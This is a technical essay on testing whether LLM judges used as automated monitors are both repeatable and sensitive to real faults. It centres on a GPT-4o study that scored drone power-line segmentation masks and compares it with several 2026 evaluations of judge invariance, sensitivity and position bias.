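Khomiakov and Frellsen also use a slope, but they fit one line to a model's accuracy across all degradation levels, with five repeats at each. They measure accuracy against known labels, so a team without labels would have to use the judge's scores instead. They caution that a significant downward slope doesn't mean performance fell at every step.

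Page's test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the severity levels are evenly spaced. The tester ranks each item's drops from smallest to largest, adds up the ranks at each level to get T with subscript k, and calculates:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,T_k$$

If severity has no effect, L averages NK(K+1)²/4. The documentation for SciPy's *page_trend_test* function has an example in which ten students rate three teaching methods from 1 to 5. L is 133.5, against an expected 120, and the exact p-value is 0.0018. The calculation would be the same for ten masks at three severity levels. Scores on a five-point scale often tie, and because SciPy doesn't adjust for ties, its exact p-values may be somewhat too high.

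The Page test can give a significant result when only one condition differs from the rest. Stadler (2017), in *The Page test is not a trend test*, simulated data with ten conditions in which only the first was different and the other nine were in random order. The result was significant about half the time with four rows of data and 88% of the time with ten. A judge that marks down the slightest damage and then gives every worse copy the same score could therefore pass. A slope fitted to all the levels has the same problem.

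The tester can leave out the clean copy and test for a trend among the damaged ones. They can also calculate the mean drop between each pair of neighbouring levels, with its interval, to find where the scores stop falling.

### Reruns and control edits as baselines

A judge's score can fall between runs even when the item is undamaged. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a certain mask a 4 or a 5 on each run. If the tester scores the mask twice, the second score will be lower than the first 25% of the time. For masks like this, a test in which 30% of damaged copies scored lower than the originals would be weak evidence of sensitivity. The tester should score the undamaged masks again and compare the share that scored lower with the share of damaged copies that did.

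The way the tester selects items can also create a false drop. Hassell and colleagues exclude items that already have the lowest score, which makes sense because those scores can't fall. But suppose a tester keeps only the masks that got a 5 on the first run, and the judge is equally likely to give each of them a 4 or a 5. A second run will average about 4.5, which looks like a half-point drop even though the masks are undamaged. To avoid this, the tester can use one set of runs to choose the items and another to measure their clean scores.

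Reruns reveal the effect of noise but not the effect of editing. The tester also needs control edits, which should go through the same steps as the damage. If the damaged masks come from an image editor, the control copies should too, with some change that doesn't matter, such as a slightly different colour for the mask. Imagine these average scores:

| Copy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 |
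| Original, scored again | 4.2 |
| Control edit | 3.9 |
| Damaged | 3.1 |

The total drop is 1.1 points, but 0.3 of it appears after a harmless edit. The fault accounts for the remaining 0.8 if the effects of the edit and the fault add up. The tester can calculate d_z and the other statistics on the differences in score between the control and damaged copies.

*MAWILE* compares a judge's response to damaged items with two baselines, its responses to reruns and to harmless edits to the prompt, rubric or conversation. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored conversations from 1 to 10, its verdict changed on 4.0% of reruns and after 12.2% of harmless edits, so noise explains only part of its response to those edits. The judge marked down 68.9% of the damaged items.

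The last of these figures may not be comparable with the other two. In a worked example of the tool with the same judge, Hassell and colleagues ignored changes of up to one point after harmless edits but counted any fall as a response to damage. A half-point fall would therefore count as "no change" after a harmless edit but as a response to damage after a damaging one. The safest approach is to apply one rule, such as "at least one point lower", to all three comparisons.

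### Floors and saturation

On a scale of 1 to 5, a score of 2 can fall by only one point, however bad the damage. The mean drop therefore depends partly on the starting scores, and two judges can have different mean drops just because one scores more generously. If one gives the clean masks an average of 4.5 and the other gives them an average of 3, their largest possible mean drops are 3.5 and 2.

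Khomiakov and Frellsen encountered a similar lower limit on accuracy. A model that guesses will be right half the time on film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a fifth of the time on reviews with five possible ratings. Accuracy had further to fall on the five-rating task, which may be why it fell more there.

A floor can also inflate d_z. If every damaged copy gets a 1, the drops vary only as much as the clean scores do. Clean scores of 5, 4, 4 and 5 would then give a mean drop of 3.5 and a d_z of about 6, but the judge might have given the same 1s to much milder damage.

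A judge's score saturates when more severe damage no longer changes it. In the power-line study, for example, fog lowered the average score by about 3.1 points at all three severities. The judge may have reached the bottom of its scale, or the fog may have ruined the masks completely at the first level, in which case a flat response is correct. Plotting the scores against intersection over union instead of the severity label would distinguish these two explanations.

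A small pilot can prevent most of these problems. The tester tries a wide range of severities on a few items and keeps the levels at which most scores fall between the clean score and the lowest possible score. Mild levels matter most, since almost any judge will notice an empty mask. Reporting how many copies got the lowest possible score at each level also helps.

### Separating the fault from a visible cue

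Even a test with careful baselines can measure the wrong thing if the degradation also adds a visible cue. When Hossain and colleagues added fog before the network drew the mask, both the image and the mask changed, so either could have caused a drop in score.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, show that judges rely on a second cue when one is available. They gave judges an image with two written answers, one correct and one altered. When the altered answer contained both a visual mistake, such as a wrong colour or count, and faulty reasoning, the judges without special training preferred the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When only the visual mistake remained, their accuracy fell by over 10%.

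The judges sometimes chose wrongly even when they could see the mistake. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong in 30.5% of the comparisons where the only mistake was visual, but for more than half of those errors, it gave the right answer when Park and colleagues asked it directly about the image. These were small models judging text, and a larger model judging masks may do better, but the experiment is a good reason to test the fault without its usual cue.

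A crossed design does this by combining each type of image with each type of mask. The tester starts with a clear image and a good mask, preferably one that a person has checked. The tester then adds simulated fog to a copy of the image. The fog leaves every object in place, so the good mask still fits. Next, the tester makes a bad mask, either by erasing part of the good one or by running the network on the foggy image. Drawing both masks on both versions of the image gives four copies of each item.

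The comparison between a clear image with a good mask and a foggy image with a bad one can't separate the following four judges, because for each of them the score falls from 4.5 to 2.0:

| What the judge responds to | Clear, good mask | Clear, bad mask | Foggy, good mask | Foggy, bad mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mask | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Only the fog | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
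| The mask, but hardly at all in fog | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The other two copies tell them apart. Writing C for clear, F for foggy, G for a good mask and B for a bad one, the average effects are:

$$\text{mask effect} = \frac{(s_{CG} - s_{CB}) + (s_{FG} - s_{FB})}{2}$$

$$\text{fog effect} = \frac{(s_{CG} - s_{FG}) + (s_{CB} - s_{FB})}{2}$$

In the order of the table, the four judges have mask effects of 2.5, 0, 1.0 and 1.5 points and fog effects of 0, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0 points. The tester can calculate both effects for each item, then find their means, intervals and d_z as before.

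The last judge needs a further calculation, because its average mask effect of 1.5 hides a difference between conditions:

$$\text{interaction} = (s_{CG} - s_{CB}) - (s_{FG} - s_{FB})$$

A bad mask lowers the judge's score by 2.5 points in clear weather but by only 0.5 points in fog, when the network is most likely to fail. The interaction is therefore 2.5 − 0.5, or 2.0 points. The floor of the scoring scale can produce the same pattern, since a foggy image with a good mask already scores 2.5 and has little room to fall.

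The fog should be light enough that a person can still trace the lines. In dense fog nobody could tell whether the mask was right, and a judge that gave it a low score would be making a reasonable guess. The tester also has to decide what the score means. If it measures mask quality, fog alone should not change it, and doubt caused by poor visibility belongs in the judge's separate confidence value. If operators want a single number for whether a frame is usable, fog may lower the score somewhat, but a bad mask must still lower it enough to trigger an alarm on a clear day.

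Erased masks can introduce cues of their own. A line that ends in a clean break doesn't look like a network's usual mistake, and a judge might reliably mark down a neat gap but barely respond to a faint or ragged one. Using both erased masks and real network errors guards against this. A similar test for text would cross factual errors with typing errors, so that some copies have a false claim in tidy prose and others have a true claim full of typos.

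## The power-line inspection study

Hossain and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o usually repeated its score for the same image, and its average score fell when simulated weather or lighting made the images worse. The researchers concluded that such a model can reliably monitor a drone's power-line masks, but this goes further than their results, because they did not check whether the scores matched the actual quality of the masks.

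### How the study worked

The images come from TTPLA, a public dataset of about 1,100 stills from 80 drone videos filmed in two US states. *TTPLA* (Abdelfattah, Wang and Wang, 2020) reports that three annotators outlined the power lines and towers by hand, taking about 45 minutes per image. The lines are difficult to segment because they can be one pixel wide and close in colour to the background. They fill only 1.68% of the dataset's pixels, so a mask that marked no lines would label about 98% of pixels correctly.

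Hossain and colleagues trained a U-Net, a compact segmentation network, for 25 epochs (passes through the clean training images). They then used Albumentations, a software library for altering images, to add fog, rain, snow, shadow or sun flare at three severities. The network drew a new mask for each altered image, and GPT-4o scored the image with the mask on top.

For the repeatability test, GPT-4o scored the clean images and each kind of altered image five times. The paper does not state the severity of the altered images in this test, the settings that define each severity, or the wording of the prompt, so another team could follow the design but could not reproduce the test exactly.

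The paper also does not state how many images the judge scored, but it was probably 217. Every agreement rate in its results matches a whole number of images out of 217. For example, 81.11% is 176 out of 217, and 33.18% is 72 out of 217. *PLGAN* (Abdelfattah, Wang and Wang, 2022), an earlier study that shares two authors with this one, split TTPLA into 905 training images and 217 test images. The image counts below assume this total of 217.

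In the sensitivity test, the average score drop for each of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity also fits a whole number divided by 217. Averages over five runs would rarely all do this. The test therefore probably used one call per image, although the methods section describes averaging over repeated runs.

### Stable scores, less stable confidence

Agreement here means that all five runs matched:

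| Images | Score agreement | Confidence agreement | ICC of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.1% | 70.0% | 0.858 |
| Sun flare | 82.5% | 60.8% | 0.901 |
| Rain | 82.9% | 58.5% | 0.888 |
| Shadow | 80.2% | 54.4% | 0.880 |
| Snow | 78.8% | 43.8% | 0.898 |
| Fog | 90.8% | 33.2% | 0.917 |

The scores were fairly repeatable. Of the 217 clean images, 176 got the same score every time. If the scores for each of the other 41 never differed by more than one point, the within-item standard deviation was about 0.2 points. The ICCs were also high, but there is doubt about how Hossain and colleagues calculated them.

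Only fog clearly changed the score agreement. For the other four corruptions, agreement differed from that for clean images by at most five images, which could easily be chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the network often found few or no lines in fog, leaving an almost empty mask that is easy to give a low score. A clean image may contain several lines, some of them faint, so the judge has more to assess. This explanation is plausible, and counting the marked pixels in each mask would test it. But Hossain and colleagues also apply it to snow, saying that agreement was higher than for clean images, although their own figures show it was lower.

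Confidence was much less stable than the score. The score and confidence both matched on all five runs for 69.6% of clean images, 60.4% with sun flare, 58.5% with rain and 33.2% with fog. These joint rates are almost the same as the rates for confidence alone, because at most one image in each condition had five identical confidence values but differing scores.

The strict tolerance for confidence partly explains this, because the disagreements on clean images were mostly small. Among images whose confidence varied between runs, the standard deviation averaged about 0.03 for clean images and about 0.13 for foggy ones, which is too large to dismiss as rounding. An alarm that depended on confidence could go off on one run but not the next for the same foggy image.

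### How far the scores fell

The table gives the average drop from the clean score, in points on the five-point scale. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between severity and average drop. Hossain and colleagues define this measure but do not report its values, so the values here are calculated from their published averages.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | ρ |
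|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 3.124 | 3.143 | 3.115 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 0.700 | 0.853 | 0.963 | 1 |
| Rain | 0.465 | 0.581 | 0.806 | 1 |
| Shadow | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.562 | −1 |
| Sun flare | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.507 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o clearly responded to the corruptions. All 15 of the 95% confidence intervals for the average drop were above zero, and the lowest began at 0.35 points. The paired effect size, d_z, was between 3.3 and 3.4 for fog and between 0.56 and 0.96 for the other corruptions.

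The paper does not give the average score for clean images, but the fog results limit its possible range. Scores run from 1 to 5, so a drop of 3.14 points at severity 2 means that the clean images averaged at least 4.14 and the foggy images at most 1.86. Even at the highest severity of snow, the average was at least 3.18.

The average score can fall even when many images keep the same score. At the lowest severity of rain, the scores fell by a total of 101 points across 217 images. If no image scored higher in the rain, at least 116 images (53%) kept the same score. Even if some did score higher, the standard deviation of the drops implies that at most about 68% of the images scored lower. Hossain and colleagues interpret such effect sizes as evidence that the judge "reliably detects meaningful structural distortions". The figures don't show this for individual images, but they don't show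 that the judge missed anything either, because light rain may have left many of the masks unharmed.

### Whether worse conditions brought lower scores

Hossain and colleagues say in their conclusion that the drops in score and confidence "increase monotonically with corruption severity", meaning that each step up in severity brings a larger drop. This is true of only two of the five corruptions, rain and snow. As severity increases, the drop for sun flare grows and then shrinks, and the drop for shadow shrinks throughout. Fog has its smallest drop at the highest severity. The average drops in confidence have the same five correlations with severity as the drops in score.

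The results section is more careful than the conclusion. It describes fog as nearly saturated and the effects of shadow and sun flare as less strictly monotonic. It notes that the drop for sun flare partly rebounds at the highest severity, but the discussion of the charts then lists sun flare among the corruptions whose drops increase steadily.

With only three severities, the correlations are weak evidence. If severity had no effect, two or more of five independent corruptions would still have a ρ of 1 about 20% of the time. The sizes of the drops are more informative. For rain, the 95% interval for the drop is 0.350 to 0.571 at the lowest severity and 0.687 to 0.922 at the highest, so the increase is probably real. The increase for snow is less certain because its two intervals overlap slightly. A paired comparison of the two severities on the same images would settle it, but the paper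 does not report one.

The data for fog, shadow and sun flare are consistent with no response to severity at all, so the negative correlations don't show that GPT-4o preferred the worse images. The three average drops differ by less than 0.03 points for fog and by 0.07 points for shadow, where the intervals overlap almost completely.

Hossain and colleagues reasonably explain this by suggesting that even the mildest fog hid the lines or made the network miss them, so thicker fog could do little further harm. The low scores in fog fit this account, since an average of 1.86 or less can't fall much further. But they would also fit a judge that gives any foggy picture a low score.

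Hossain and colleagues suggest that the damage from shadow and sun flare was local and often left the lines unbroken. They add that strong glare may hide some of the clutter in an image. The example code in the Albumentations documentation confines sun flare to the top half of the image and shadow to the bottom half. If the researchers used similar settings, a darker shadow might have fallen on bare ground and left the mask unchanged.

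The severity labels could also be at fault. Albumentations chooses parts of these effects at random. For example, its documentation for the standard fog effect describes randomly placed circles and an intensity drawn from a range. If the software placed a new shadow at each severity, the mild one might have crossed a power line and the severe one missed it. Comparing each mask with the hand-drawn outlines would show whether the masks got worse from one severity to the next.

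### Unstable confidence is not low confidence

Confidence agreement measures how consistent the judge's confidence is between runs, not how high it is. A judge that switched between 0.90 and 0.95 would have high confidence but no agreement. Hossain and colleagues treat the fall in agreement as a good sign, writing that "the judge appropriately becomes less certain" when visual cues degrade, but the fall does not by itself show that the judge's confidence was lower.

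The sensitivity test measures the level of confidence. In fog, GPT-4o's average confidence fell by 0.73 to 0.74, to at most about 0.26. In snow, it fell by only 0.10 to 0.15, although confidence agreement was 26 percentage points lower than on clean images. GPT-4o's apparent caution in snow is therefore mostly inconsistency, which is a fault in a monitor.

It is also unclear what GPT-4o's confidence refers to. If most of the foggy masks were empty and obviously bad, as the paper suggests, a judge should have been highly confident in giving them a low score. GPT-4o may have been rating how clearly it could see the lines, or rating the mask a second time. Average confidence fell by 0.10 to 0.15 for every point that the average score fell under the four corruptions other than fog, and by about 0.24 under fog. This steady relation suggests that confidence may add little information beyond the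 score.

The judge's confidence is useful for monitoring if its scores are right more often when its confidence is high. Testing this would require knowing which scores were right.

### Fog in the image or faults in the mask

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the judge is "perceptually grounded in segmentation reliability cues", such as missing or wrongly marked lines. Their results cannot establish this, because every corruption changed both the photograph and the mask, and they did not use a crossed design to separate the two effects.

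A newer study gives some reason to suspect that judges respond to general appearance. In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed judges the outputs of competing computer-vision methods from published papers and asked which was best on a named criterion, such as the completeness of a surface. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the winner named in the source paper. When they replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six judges in this test, all newer than GPT-4o, kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

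The winning output may often have been better in several ways at once, so a judge could have ignored the quality it was supposed to assess and lost little accuracy. Similarly, GPT-4o could have lowered its scores in fog without checking whether the mask followed the lines.

The fog may also be unrealistic, although Hossain and colleagues say their corruptions avoid artificial artefacts that could confuse the judge. The standard fog effect in Albumentations consists of semi-transparent circles and a blur, and ignores distance. In real fog, a distant stretch of power line fades more than a near one. The library has a separate effect that accounts for distance, but Hossain and colleagues do not specify which one they used. Results from real foggy flights could therefore differ from the study's.

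### The missing comparison with true mask quality

The hand-drawn outlines would have allowed a stronger test. The corruptions don't move the power lines, so the original outlines still apply to the foggy and snowy images. Hossain and colleagues could have calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of all 3,472 masks (217 images, each in one clean and 15 altered versions) and compared it with GPT-4o's scores to see whether masks that lost more overlap also lost more points, including among images with the same weather.

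Results from the earlier study suggest that GPT-4o may have been too generous. In *PLGAN*, Abdelfattah and colleagues tested two versions of U-Net on TTPLA's 217 test images. Their IoU scores were only 0.49 and 0.52, and both networks missed more than 40% of the power-line pixels. IoU is a harsh measure for thin objects, since a line drawn one pixel to the side can lose most of its overlap. But even when the researchers allowed a shift of two pixels, the networks missed nearly a fifth of the line pixels.

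If the U-Net in the judge study was about as good, GPT-4o gave masks with substantial gaps an average score of at least 4.14 out of 5. But that U-Net was trained differently, so its masks may have been better or worse. The prompt might also have defined a 4 as a mask that covers most of the lines. The published results don't show which of these possibilities is true.

In *Audit After Segmentation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took correct masks of objects in videos, damaged copies in known ways, and asked models to estimate each mask's IoU and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Video-LLaMA3-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B accepted most of the masks, while Ming-Flash-Omni rejected most of them, including the undamaged ones.

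Gemini 3 Flash was more balanced, but its IoU estimates had a typical error of about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 78 to 79 out of 100 at recognising masks with a piece missing, but below 5 for masks that were slightly too large or too small. It might therefore notice a gap in a power-line mask but miss that a mask was drawn slightly too wide. The task also required models to identify the right object from sound and a written description, so the results may not apply directly to power lines.

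A judge trained for the task can follow true quality much more closely. In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called SegAE on more than four million pairs of medical image slices and masks of known quality. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with the true Dice score, an overlap measure closely related to IoU. On a separate dataset, the correlation was 0.85 for masks the researchers shrank and 0.78 for masks they expanded. A team could train a similar judge on TTPLA, but would need to check that the judge still worked on images from new locations.

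Without such a comparison, the power-line study supports using GPT-4o to flag frames that look like the densest simulated fog. It does not show that GPT-4o would notice a broken line in a clear photograph, the kind of silent error the monitor is meant to catch.

Newer models may do better, but they still miss many segmentation errors. In *SERA*, An, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra review organ masks in medical scans and compared its findings with expert reference masks. Without the study's additional aids, the model found 59% of the image slices that contained errors, and 62.5% of the slices it flagged did contain one. Organ-specific guidance on where to look and a second check of the findings raised these figures to 78% and 79%, respectively.

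The aids made more difference than the choice of recent model. They raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 17.6 percentage points. In a much cheaper version of the system that reviews only selected slices, the best and worst of eight recent models differed by 5.3 points. Similar aids for power lines might include enlarged views along each line and a measurement of every gap, which would direct the judge's attention to the mask.

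## Judges that pass one test and fail the other

Several studies from 2026 measured both how consistently LLM judges repeat their verdicts and how they respond to real changes in quality. Some judges almost never changed a verdict on a rerun but missed most of the drops in quality. In one study, the judge that detected the most changes was also the worst at repeating its own grades. A team therefore can't infer a judge's sensitivity from its repeatability.

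### Small changes to scientific claims

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could detect when a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. They edited the sentences and kept only the edits whose effect at least two of three human annotators had confirmed.

Each judge graded the sentences at temperature zero, and the researchers used a threshold to turn the grades into verdicts. Moving the threshold to increase invariance reduces sensitivity, so they chose a threshold for each judge that kept invariance at 0.90 or higher. On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but it changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

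| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |

Llama 4 Scout would pass any ordinary stability test. It repeated its grade 97% of the time and changed its verdict after only 2.1% of the harmless edits. But it also kept its verdict after more than 90% of the edits that made a claim too strong. Those edits changed its verdict only about seven percentage points more often than the harmless ones did.

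Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive of the seven judges, but it gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. A team that chose its judge by exact agreement between runs would have rejected it first. The noise mattered less once the threshold had turned grades into verdicts. Only 8.3% of Haiku's verdicts changed after harmless edits, so its grades must usually have moved without crossing the threshold.

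Haiku also used the grading scale more finely than GLM-4.7-Flash, with nine usable thresholds compared with two. A judge that uses only a few grades is more likely to repeat them. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also had nine usable thresholds and repeated its grade 68% of the time.

The judges noticed some kinds of edit much more often than others. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the seven judges, with invented examples in brackets:

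| Edit | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantity ("some plants" to "all plants") | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition ("in dry soil") | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Widen the group ("maize" to "cereals") | 29.9% |
| Add emphasis ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge ("may help" to "helps") | 21.0% |
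| Harmless: reorder the clauses | 8.4% |
| Harmless: use more formal wording | 5.3% |
| Harmless: change the formatting | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues divide the damaging edits into those that make a claim cover more cases and those that make it more certain. Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for the wider claims and 0.262 for the more certain ones, and all seven judges were more sensitive to the wider claims. When planning the study, the researchers had reasoned that deleting a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no word to show that something is missing.

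That explanation is plausible for hedges but doesn't fit every deletion. Judges noticed a missing condition more often than a wider group, perhaps because deleting a condition usually removes more text. Another way of grouping the edits also explained more of the variation. The safest conclusion is that judges often miss the deletion of a hedge, which is a common way for a summary to overstate its source.

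### What the independence argument rules out

The proof that invariance and sensitivity don't limit each other relies on an artificial judge. This judge would need information about which kind of edit produced each copy in order to respond to harmless and damaging edits at any chosen rates. The proof therefore doesn't show that every combination is equally likely among real judges. But the seven judges tested did vary widely in sensitivity, from 0.093 to 0.561, even though all had an invariance above 0.90.

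Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning against combining the two figures into one score. Suppose a team takes a weighted average of invariance, S, and sensitivity, R:

$$g = \lambda S + (1-\lambda)R$$

A judge that gives every item the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, so its combined score is λ, the weight on invariance. If λ is 0.8, this judge scores 0.80, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which responds to some real changes, scores only 0.77. With equal weights, the constant judge scores 0.50 and Llama 4 Scout scores 0.54, so a pass mark that excluded the constant judge could easily admit Llama 4 Scout.

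A team could score each judge with a single number, the lower of the two figures. The constant judge would then get 0, as would a judge that changes its verdict after every edit, so any pass mark above zero would exclude both. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that no single number can separate good judges from broken ones. Reporting the two figures separately is still better, because they call for different repairs. A judge with low invariance needs to stop responding to irrelevant features, while one with low sensitivity needs to respond to more of the relevant ones.

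If the two properties are independent, methods that make a judge more stable need not make it more sensitive. Chen and colleagues predict this of majority voting and panels of judges. An appendix lists both tests of the prediction as not yet run, although the conclusion reads as if they had been. Voting could even lower sensitivity to faults that a judge usually misses, because it reinforces the usual verdict.

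### Stable on reruns, unstable after harmless edits

A judge can also be highly repeatable and still react to things that don't matter. Hassell and colleagues, at the research company Megagon Labs, tested three judges on three tasks in September 2026. The judges scored conversations from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench), chose the better of two answers to a search question (Search Arena), and marked answers to maths problems right or wrong (GSM8K). Each range covers two sets of edits, written by different language models:

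| Task and judge | Changed on rerun | Changed after a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 62.9–65.4% |
| MT-Bench: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65.4–68.9% |
| MT-Bench: Gemma 3 4B | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47.4–53.0% |
| Search Arena: GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | not tested |
| Search Arena: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | not tested |
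| Search Arena: Gemma 3 4B | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | not tested |
| GSM8K: GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| GSM8K: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| GSM8K: Gemma 3 4B | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

There is no detection figure for Search Arena because damaging one of two answers doesn't necessarily make it the worse one.

Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was both the most repeatable judge on Search Arena and the most affected by harmless edits. These edits changed its verdict about 40 times as often as reruns did. The tool's list of harmless edits includes swapping the two answers, so a preference for one position may explain some of the changes. On MT-Bench, the same model was the least affected by harmless edits, so a team can't assume that a judge's invariance on one task will carry over to another.

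On the maths problems, Gemma changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts on reruns and detected only about a tenth of the damaged answers. Yet its verdicts matched the known labels about 90% of the time. This could happen if most of the undamaged answers were correct, since a judge that passed nearly everything would then usually be right. A monitoring team that checked its judge against mostly good outputs could be misled in the same way.

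Individual edits can have large effects that an average hides. When Hassell and colleagues changed only the order of the criteria in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubric, its verdict changed on 15.9% of MT-Bench items, compared with 4.0% on reruns. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

Norman and colleagues found a similar gap in June 2026, when they measured repeatability and position bias in 16 judges. They ran each judge three to five times at temperature zero, with caching turned off. To measure position bias, they showed the judge every pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

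Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 judges, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had a position bias of 0.192, which would mean it chose the same position about 69% of the time if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Other judges were both repeatable and fairly even-handed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a reliability of 0.977 and a bias of 0.038. High repeatability therefore doesn't indicate whether a judge is biased.

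Rerunning the judges was also a poor guide to how they handled harder questions. Average test-retest reliability fell only from 0.943 on MT-Bench to 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has more difficult questions with objectively correct answers. But the median share of verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places rose from 9% to 17%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%.

A monitor that scores one output at a time cannot have position bias, but its scores could still be consistently biased by another irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the mask on a drone image. Only control edits would reveal this bias.

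### When more noise changes nothing

Khomiakov and Frellsen proposed in March 2026 that a team should reject a judge for a task if adding noise to its input does not make it perform worse. Their slope test fits a straight line to the model's performance across the noise levels:

$$P_{k,r} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 n_k + \varepsilon_{k,r} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{\hat\beta_1}{\text{SE}(\hat\beta_1)}$$

P is the model's performance on repeat r at noise level k, nₖ is the amount of noise, and ε is random variation. The slope, β₁, is the change in performance per unit of noise, and SE is its standard error. The task passes if the slope is significantly below zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

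The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, business reviews and financial news, with 20 worked examples in each prompt. Its accuracy fell significantly on all four text datasets as the researchers dropped words or added typing errors. Over the full severity scale from 0 to 1, the line fitted to its accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on one set of film reviews (IMDB) and by 42 points on another (SST-2).

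The researchers added random noise to tables of numbers, in proportion to how much each column normally varies. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets, and performance fell on 5 of 21 datasets that required predicting a number. The count of 49 may be too high, because the researchers tried two kinds of noise and counted a dataset if either had an effect. For 17 of the 49, only one did. Even if noise had no real effect on any of the 138 datasets, about seven would show a significant effect from each kind of noise by chance.

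The researchers suggest that text and tables may differ because the model relies on shortcuts or memorised associations in tables instead of the numbers themselves. The model may also have been close to guessing on many of the tables, in which case it had little accuracy to lose. On a dataset that asks whether a person's eyes were open during a brain recording, the fitted slope was zero to four decimal places under both kinds of noise. A model that gave every recording the same answer would produce that result.

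However, the text and table datasets differed in subject as well as format. All four text datasets were about sentiment, which language models handle well, while the tables ranged from medical records to chess positions. The noise also left non-numerical columns untouched, so the model may sometimes have had enough information to answer correctly. Steady accuracy can therefore mean either that the model ignores the data or that it can answer correctly despite the noise.

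Khomiakov and Frellsen ran the model again without noise on 124 of the classification datasets. Median accuracy was 61.8% on the datasets where noise had made no difference and 69.1% on the others. The model was also steadier on the first group, with a median standard deviation between repeats of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.2 on the others. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero, so this is weak evidence. But if the pattern is real, a team that kept only the steadiest tasks would tend to keep those where the model ignored its input.

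These results also concern accuracy, which should fall because the model has worse evidence, rather than a judge's scores, which should fall because the output is worse.

### Errors in reading images

Park and colleagues used their direct questions about the images to find out why judges missed visual errors. In comparisons where the only mistake was visual, a judge that chose the false answer and also got the direct question wrong had misread the image. A judge that chose the false answer but got the direct question right had read the image correctly but not used that information in its choice.

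| Judge | Misread the image | Read it correctly but chose wrongly | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

The second cause was the larger one for all three judges, so asking a judge simple questions about an image is not enough to test it. A model might correctly report a gap in a power line when asked, but still give the mask a 4 when scoring it. The sensitivity test has to use the same scoring prompt as the monitor.

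The last judge in the table is a version of Flex-Judge-VL-7B that Park and colleagues trained on about 3,000 examples. Each example had a correct answer, a copy with a visual mistake, and a third version that added faulty reasoning. A language model wrote the training mistakes, so the judge might partly have learned to recognise that model's editing style, and the study had no control edits to check this. But the trained judge's scores also agreed better with human scores on a separate benchmark, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

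The best models of late 2026 read images much better than these small models, but they still make mistakes that surprise people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, though that share depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers selected partly because at least one model got them wrong. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which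 tests intuitive judgments about pictures, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts to visual perception.

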